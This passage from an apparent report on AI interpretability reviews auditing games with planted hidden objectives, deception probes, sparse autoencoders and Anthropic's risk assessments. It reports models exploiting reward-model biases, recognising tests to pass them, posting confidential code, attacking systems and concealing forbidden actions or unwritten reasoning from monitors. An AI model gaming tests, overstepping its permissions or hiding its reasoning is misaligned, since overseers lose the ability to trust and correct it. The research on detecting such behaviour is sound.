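*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, which Goodfire uses to find features. The paper tested sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automatic scoring system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found something the model learned, since some of the structure may come from the text itself.

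### Planting a flaw

Testers who put a fault into a model know what a good explanation should reveal. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several faults in image classifiers. The explanations could show that a classifier relied on the background instead of the object, but they did not reliably identify mislabelled training images.

A 2022 follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the more realistic case in which the inspector doesn't know which fault to look for. The methods did poorly, especially when the misleading signal was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. Some methods also indicated that a classifier relied on a signal it did not use. These studies cover image classifiers and older methods, so they don't show how well current tools work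 on language models. Adebayo later co-founded Guide Labs.

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a language model and other groups try to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game, which was run at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of these graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited the others, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

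Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the aim. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. This shows that access to the weights and training data helps auditors, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because auditors can search training data for suspicious documents without interpretability.

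Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI agent to audit. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%.

One successor from 2026 addresses the problem of the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models. The verbalizer, *V*, turns an internal state *h* into a description in ordinary English, and the reconstructor, *R*, tries to recover *h* from the description alone. Training makes the recovered state as close as possible to the original:

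error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reasoning is that if *R* can rebuild the state from a description, the description must contain information about the state. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines. They could also succeed without seeing the training data. This is better evidence for interpretability than the 2025 game provided.

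However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. Because the two models learn together, they could in principle develop a private code in which "harbour" stands for something unrelated to ships. A description could also include a false statement that doesn't make the reconstruction worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt.

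Diff Mining is a method that searches for the effects of fine-tuning. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists it among its work from May 2026. On models with injected biases, it found more than a third of the biases without guidance on where to look.

A detection rate like this makes it possible to calculate what a clean audit is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a hidden flaw before the audit, and *s* the share of flaws that the method finds. If the method never raises a false alarm, then

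P(flaw, given that the audit found nothing) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If one model in ten has a flaw, a method that finds a third of flaws lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to only 6.9% when it finds nothing, while a method that finds 95% of them lowers it to 0.6%. Both figures hold only if real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and a planted flaw, such as a fondness for chocolate taught through special documents, may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerged gradually in ordinary training.

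### Predicting the effect of a change

An explanation of a mechanism implies what should happen when someone alters the mechanism. Suppose researchers say that a lender's network refused an applicant because a group of neurons registered missed payments. If they are right, switching those neurons off should turn the refusal into an approval, and switching them on for an applicant with no missed payments should cause a refusal. Switching them off should not change refusals based on low income.

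Testers should write down these predictions beforehand and repeat the experiment on random neurons, as Basu and colleagues did with random concepts in Steerling-8B.

An explanation can be right even when a prediction based on it fails. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences with the right person's name. When they deleted the components that copied the name, other components copied it instead. Someone who deleted only the first group and saw little change might have wrongly concluded that those components did nothing.

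A feature can also detect something without affecting what the model does. A preliminary study by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) uses a feature's connections to later parts of the network to predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. If a feature tracks deception but doesn't affect behaviour, developers could use it to monitor for deception, but deleting it would not make the model honest.

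### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The usual kind of probe multiplies a network's internal state *h* by a list of weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result to a probability:

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Researchers train a deception classifier on examples labelled honest or deceptive. The classifier takes little compute to run, so a developer can apply it to every answer. *Monitoring concepts*, from the overview Shallow Review, describes a modest aim of flagging "some hidden misalignment in deployed systems".

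*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a deception probe on an open model with 70 billion parameters. With the threshold set so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, it detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in the test sets. The researchers still considered this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

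When deception is rare, most of the probe's alarms can be false. If a model gave a million answers and 100 were deceptive, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be genuine. Staff would need a second check to find the genuine ones. The probe could also catch a smaller share of deceptive answers in use, since the model may deceive people in ways that the training examples didn't include.

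Probes show only that information is present in a network. Even if a probe can detect an applicant's gender from a hiring model, the model may not use gender to decide. To find out, researchers have to change that information and see whether the decision changes.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so it looks for a larger set of features of which only a few are active at a time. It computes the feature activations *f* from the state *h*, then rebuilds the state from them:

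f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state, and the second penalises having many active features. People or language models then label each feature from the text that activates it. The method can find concepts that nobody thought to search for.

An autoencoder never rebuilds a model's internal state exactly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the state at a single layer with the rebuilt one usually reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoders of that time evidently left out a lot that the models were using. Newer ones may leave out less, but an auditor should still ask for this figure.

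Barez and colleagues list other known problems. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and retraining from a different random start produces different features. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in cases that a more specific feature covers. This could be dangerous in an audit, because a feature labelled "deception" might not activate when a model is deceptive about test results if a feature labelled "software testing" has absorbed those cases.

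In 2025, Google DeepMind compared the two tools at recognising harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*) reports that ordinary probes did better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In this test, researchers already knew what they wanted to detect, whereas the main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal things researchers didn't expect.

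The tools are still improving. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers by averaging over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their new version mostly discards these positions and filters out spurious words. It identifies the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, so conclusions drawn from the older version may need to be rechecked.

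### Finding a fault and ruling one out

One confirmed example is enough to show that a model has a dangerous feature. To show that it has none, researchers would need a complete list of its features, with labels that hold in every context. They would also have to establish that harmless features can't combine to cause harm, and account for untested inputs. The tests described above can increase confidence on each of these points, but no current tool establishes all of them for a large language model.

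Positive findings also need careful interpretation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model sometimes took actions its users didn't want, such as posting confidential code publicly. Interpretability tools showed that features associated with concealment, manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. The summary concludes that the model was "internally aware its actions were deceptive".

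Activity in the feature associated with concealment is good reason to investigate, since the model's written reasoning left its awareness unclear. But the feature might be active because the model intends to conceal something, or because it is considering how its action will look to others. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by suppressing the feature and checking whether the model still hides what it did. If the feature had been inactive, researchers could have concluded little, because the autoencoder might have split concealment into features with other labels or missed it entirely.

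### Proofs from mechanistic understanding

A proof could close this gap. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to construct one from an understanding of a network's mechanism.

The networks were tiny transformers with one layer and one attention head, the part that sets how much weight each input gets. Their task was to pick the largest number in a short list. Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. A computer can prove how accurate such a network is by trying every list, but the work multiplies by 64 for every number added to the list.

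Studying the weights revealed a simpler way to prove accuracy. The attention head focuses mostly on the largest number, and the network then copies whatever the head focuses on. A proof can therefore establish a lower limit on accuracy across all lists by checking how strongly each number attracts attention and what it contributes to the answer. Apart from a small factor, the computation needed for one family of proofs grows with the cube of the range of numbers, regardless of the list's length.

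The computer checks each step against the actual weights, so a mistaken explanation can lead to a weak guarantee or none at all, but not a false one. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starts. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism. More faithful understanding gave tighter limits, so the tightness of a limit is a test of how faithful the explanation is.

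Scaling this up is difficult because real weights never follow the simple mechanism exactly. The deviations look like noise, and a proof usually has to assume that they all push the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose there are 1,000 deviations of 0.001 each. If they were random and independent, they would typically add up to about 0.03, but the worst case is 1, which could easily change the answer. Gross and colleagues identify the way such errors accumulate as a key obstacle. Even for these small networks, the guarantee is about average accuracy. A proof of at least 95% accuracy would leave up to about 840,000 of the 16.8 million lists without a proved answer, much like the 10,000 unexplained decisions.

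*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes dealing with small details using ideas from renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to describe a system at a coarser scale. A physicist can predict how water flows without tracking each molecule, and can often say how much the ignored details could matter. Greenspan and colleagues hope to do the same for a neural network by grouping its fine-grained features into coarser ones and limiting the influence of whatever they leave out.

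Sparse autoencoders already suggest such scales. A small one may find a single "scientist" feature, which a larger one splits into features for Einstein, Turing and others. An auditor could safely use the coarse feature if a theorem showed that the differences between scientists had almost no effect on the behaviour being audited. This would be harder to show for deception, which might depend on a rare detail that the coarse feature leaves out.

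The paper has not yet achieved all that its title suggests. It is a research agenda meant to support "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" for when fine details are safe to ignore. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks satisfy the strict conditions used in physics, and what counts as scale in a network is still an open question. No large language model has a safety guarantee of this kind yet.

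### Whether interpretability can find deception

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that developers need something like a brain scan for AI, to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power that a model might not show during tests. He set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but feared that very powerful models might arrive before the tools were ready.

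Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* quotes Amodei's phrase "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and explains why the race might be winnable. Biologists have made great progress on living systems despite indirect and imperfect measurements, whereas researchers can read every number in a neural network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Language models can also do much of the labelling. Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people were working on interpretability full time, so slow progress may partly reflect how few people were working on it. Goodfire sells interpretability and has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right about access. However, reading every number doesn't reveal which combinations of them matter, and the number of combinations grows with the model.

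Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks current approaches are unlikely to yield highly reliable ways of detecting deception in a superhuman system. He argues in a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that the tools make errors and researchers have no good way of knowing what the tools have missed. He also doubts that watching a model's behaviour will be reliable, because a capable deceptive model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. He therefore recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

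Layering methods helps less when they tend to miss the same models. If three methods each miss 30% of deceptive models and their errors are independent, all three miss only 2.7%. If their errors overlap, the combined figure could be as high as 30%. Adding interpretability to behavioural tests has an advantage here, because the two use different evidence and may therefore make different mistakes. Combining two interpretability tools that rely on the same theory of features would help less.

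Nanda's team has since changed its own work accordingly, moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio of LawZero, examined the whole field and asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They see a need for this understanding because behavioural tests are not robust against sophisticated deception, but they consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures those tests miss. They also list false confidence, based on a partial or incorrect understanding, among the risks of interpretability. According to the University of Oxford's summary, understanding models would not solve AI safety on its own, but it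 could help people find hidden behaviours and correct what models have learned.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. A tool that detects most problems could meet Amodei's target and still miss the rare deceptive model that worries Nanda. A developer who wants to claim that a model is free of deception needs a tool that catches those rare models too.

### What weight interpretability carried in release decisions

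The clearest practical success so far came in 2025, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had a measured misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal state that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model was running, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

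Behavioural tests alone had been falsely reassuring, and interpretability exposed the error. The 8% figure is less certain. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate might be higher. The subtraction could also have disturbed the model in other ways.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders in a similar way before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. In both audits, interpretability helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its other tests.

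Anthropic gave interpretability the same role in two formal risk assessments. In both, Anthropic argues that past experience makes dangerous misalignment unlikely, that an alignment assessment found none, and that the model could not have undermined this assessment. It supports the last claim with six kinds of evidence, listed in the same order both times: the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, its awareness of tests, its ability to carry out sabotage, the faithfulness of its written reasoning, exercises with deliberately misaligned models, and "exploratory" interpretability investigations. If a reviewer rejected the interpretability evidence, the other five kinds would remain.

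Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more elaborate argument with eight claims. None of the claims or sub-claims in its table of contents mentions interpretability. It calculates the risk from three kinds of misalignment: the known kind, an unknown kind that appears in many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in special ones. As the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, each contributes

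chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Claim 1, the most important according to the post, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. Many of the later claims depend on it because they rely on the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none.

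The evidence for Claim 1 is mainly behavioural. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that in tests the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. He objects that a model with covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide those capabilities, but grants that evidence from natural language autoencoders "provides some reassurance". Anthropic lists among its own report's limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes.

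The report defines misalignment by what a reasonable person would object to if they fully understood the model's computation, for instance through "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". By this definition, Anthropic can't yet directly observe the misalignment whose risk it is assessing.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public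 version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. If interpretability had given strong evidence that the models had no dangerous goals, the reviewers would have had less need to rely on the models' limited capabilities. Those limits are also the part of the argument most likely to disappear as models improve.

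Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. In the year before the update, it moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research.

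Lindsey says the main reason for the change is urgency, so it doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. Claude models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable evidence of this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

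This affects the argument in the August report, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model but not Mythos 5.2. Claim 1 relied partly on the models being bad at unwritten reasoning. For a model that is much better at it, Anthropic would need other evidence that the model can't deceive its overseers, and interpretability would have to provide more of the evidence.

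## Whether people catch more errors when they can see the reasoning

Developers who promise human oversight often assume that people will notice and overrule a model's wrong advice if they can see its reasoning. Researchers have tested this assumption in dozens of experiments, with mixed results.

### Measuring whether people catch errors

In a fair test, everyone gets the same advice from the model on the same cases, and people are randomly assigned to see explanations or not. Some of the advice must be wrong so that there are errors to catch.

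Researchers also need to count good and bad advice separately. Suppose the advice is right in a share *q* of cases, people follow a share *a* of the right advice, and they replace a share *r* of the wrong advice with the correct answer. Then

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × r

For a model that is right 90% of the time, explanations could raise *a*, the share of correct outputs people accept, from 80% to 90% while lowering *r*, the share of errors they correct, from 50% to 10%. The accuracy of people's final answers would then rise from 77% to 82%. A developer who reported only accuracy would announce an improvement, although over-reliance had got much worse. A claim that people will catch the model's errors depends on *r*.

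Ratings of trust or satisfaction can't replace counts of the errors people catch, because someone may trust a system more and use it less well. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found that they do, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the unfavourable studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that researchers had chosen because they were wrong.

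The comparison group needs advice without explanations, because advice usually helps by itself. In one study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with unexplained advice and 88.5% with explained advice. Ud Din and colleagues list this among the favourable results, but the 0.8-point difference between the two kinds of advice could easily be chance.

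### A readable model and its large mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model simple enough to read in full. Some participants could see the number by which the model multiplied each feature, while others could not see inside the model. The model also appeared to use either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed.

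Participants in the first experiment practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual, and the model priced them far too high. The 2021 version of the paper gives the example of an apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

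People who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they didn't follow it more closely when that would have helped them, and people with a clear model corrected its large mistakes less than people with a black box did. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had similar results.

In later experiments, the clear model no longer put people at a disadvantage when they made their own estimate before seeing the model, or when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible numbers had overloaded people, who then overlooked the bathrooms. In an analysis they had not planned, the people who saw all eight features with their numbers did worst, both at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

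The participants were laypeople, and in the first experiment they received a flat fee of $2.50, so they had little reason to study the model. An estate agent might do better. The result also doesn't contradict the asthma rule example, because the doctors on that project were looking for faults in a model before anyone used it, whereas the online participants had to judge one case after another, as a clinician on a ward does.

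### Clinicians and a biased model

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw image-based explanations, which gave them a chance to notice the bias.

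Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with each kind of advice.

| Advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model. This could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up for the full loss.

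### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning in sentences, which are easier to dispute than heat maps or lists of numbers. The most favourable recent trial in medicine tested explanations of this kind. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases each. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, as a short answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning.

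| Form of advice | Gain over working alone (points) | Advice correct | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5.0 | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 2.5 | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with sound explanations and cases with faulty ones. Step-by-step reasoning did better than the short answer by 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), a large improvement for specialists who had worked in medicine for nearly 14 years on average.

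Part of the gain may have come from better advice, though. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, so the radiologists in that group received 16 correct diagnoses instead of 15. If the advice was otherwise equally good, the extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of seeing the reasoning from the effect of getting better advice. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice and its explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. When they analyzed only the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, and the difference was no longer significant. They argue that this analysis leaves out the cases where support made the most difference. But in those cases the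 groups received advice of different quality, so it is hard to tell what the explanations added.

The paper attributes the gain to radiologists getting better at judging whether the advice was right. The table supports this explanation only for the comparison with the ranked list, which led radiologists to follow most of the wrong diagnoses. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the short answer as with the step-by-step reasoning. They also followed correct diagnoses at least as readily when the step-by-step reasoning was faulty (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%), so it's doubtful that they were checking each step.

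### Two results from one group in dermatology

A team led by researchers at the German Cancer Research Center has twice tested explanations for skin cancer diagnosis. Its program distinguishes melanomas from moles. It labels the signs it finds with dermatologists' terms, such as "thick branched lines", and outlines them on the image.

In the first test, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports that 116 clinicians gave the right diagnosis 72.3% of the time when a program advised them without explanations and 73.2% when it explained its advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With explanations, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the program by 18%. They also agreed with 67.9% of its wrong diagnoses, up from 63.0%, though this increase could also be due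 to chance.

The second test was more favourable. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report that explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so the gain is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

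The team suggests several reasons for the better result. Participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image, the program was more accurate, and it displayed only the explanation it was most confident about instead of all of them. The last reason fits the idea that too much information can make people miss the part that matters.

Practice may also explain any improvement in the second round. Every dermatologist saw the explanations in that round, at least two weeks after judging the same images without them, and no group repeated the task without explanations. The paper cites evidence that radiologists remember medical images poorly, so recognition probably mattered little. But people can get better at a task through practice even if they don't remember the cases.

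### Adding up the studies

Single experiments can mislead, and reviews of many experiments find at best a small average benefit from explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes 13 clinical studies that measured how explanations affect performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. This count gives small and large effects the same weight, but it shows that developers can't assume explanations will help.

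Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles that were not limited to medicine. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no advice. Explanations added only a small gain over unexplained advice in studies with 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

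A more hopeful reading is that most experiments don't let people learn when to trust the model. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. They defined synergy as how much better a person and an AI do together than the better of the two does alone, and measured it in standard deviations. When participants got explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31, so the pair did clearly worse. When they got both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

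An explanation is plausibly more useful to someone who has seen which explanations accompany wrong answers. But none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomly assign feedback. Doctors may also not learn whether a diagnosis was right for weeks, if at all.

Explanations don't always improve accuracy, even when people get feedback. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income, and told them after every decision whether they had been right. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them an answer alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations significantly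 changed accuracy. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and in an exploratory analysis, their reliance on wrong answers grew at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Twenty decisions may have been too few for participants to learn from the feedback.

### When checking is easier than solving

Someone who receives advice can accept it, solve the problem alone, or check the explanation. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than solving the problem and is likely to expose a mistake. A route drawn through a maze meets both conditions, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A heat map on a chest X-ray usually doesn't, because the doctor still has to make the diagnosis.

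A highlighted area can even hide a mistake. Suppose a program highlights the lower left of a mole and a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there. The dermatologist will naturally assume that the program reacted to that feature, when it may have reacted to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area. In their first paper, Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. To close the gap, they had their program name the signs it found.

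Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two kinds of task, one of which was visual puzzles where people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment with these puzzles, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation didn't make them more accurate.

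The second task used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly, and gave each of four groups of 20 people a different kind of support.

| Support | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
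| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's own explanations followed more of its good advice and corrected more of its bad advice. They were more accurate than the AI, which scored 60% on these questions. Among another 100 people who tried the visual puzzles, those who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI support, though the differences between those groups could be due to chance.

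Ease of checking would explain the contrast. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, the reader has to re-examine the shapes and redo much of the original work. However, the two tasks used different AI models, which could also contribute to the contrast. The expert's explanations were also checkable but helped much less, so other qualities of an explanation must matter too.

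An explanation also has to contain something its reader doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the analysis found that these explanations added little useful information to what people already had. Researchers can therefore test people without explanations first, then choose explanations that supply what those people miss.

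People may also notice more of a model's mistakes if they form their own view before seeing its advice, as in the third apartment experiment. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy only if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis. Having people form their own view first may therefore protect them against bad advice but also make good advice less useful, which is another reason to measure the effects of good and bad advice separately.

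### What a developer should have to show

The evidence doesn't support a general claim either way about whether people catch more errors when they can see the reasoning. A developer who relies on explanations as a safeguard therefore needs results from its own users, tasks and screens. If the company selling the ventilator software says that doctors will notice bad advice, it should test doctors from the kind of unit that will use the software, including junior doctors on night shifts. The test should use mistakes the model really makes, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

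The test also has to be large enough. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 400 decisions on wrong advice in each group to detect an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of errors corrected. In practice they would need more, because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning made only about 92 decisions on wrong advice.

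If the hazard is something other than a wrong answer, the developer has to measure that hazard instead. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, warns that judging people and AI by accuracy alone risks encouraging unfair decisions. The study found that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer.

The company should also compare its explanations with simpler safeguards. In the apartment experiments, warning people about unusual cases removed the clear model's disadvantage without explaining how the model worked. Another option is to hide the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a method in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks ties. This method was more accurate than showing people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse at detecting fake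 hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so made poor tie-breakers. It also takes a second person's time whenever the first disagrees with the AI.

Good results in the laboratory may not carry over to clinical practice. In the logic experiment, 40% of the advice was wrong, so participants had a reason to stay alert. Doctors who see one mistake in several hundred cases may stop checking. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that followed doctors' decisions in real time during ordinary work. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps from an accurate model and did not change their diagnoses.

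The company should also state how many errors remain after people check the model's answers. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and its users correct 47.5% of those errors, the best rate in the logic experiment, about 26 of every 1,000 decisions will still be wrong because someone accepted bad advice or failed to find the right answer. The hospital can compare that figure with how many mistakes its doctors make per 1,000 decisions without the model.

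## Measuring harm once the system is in use

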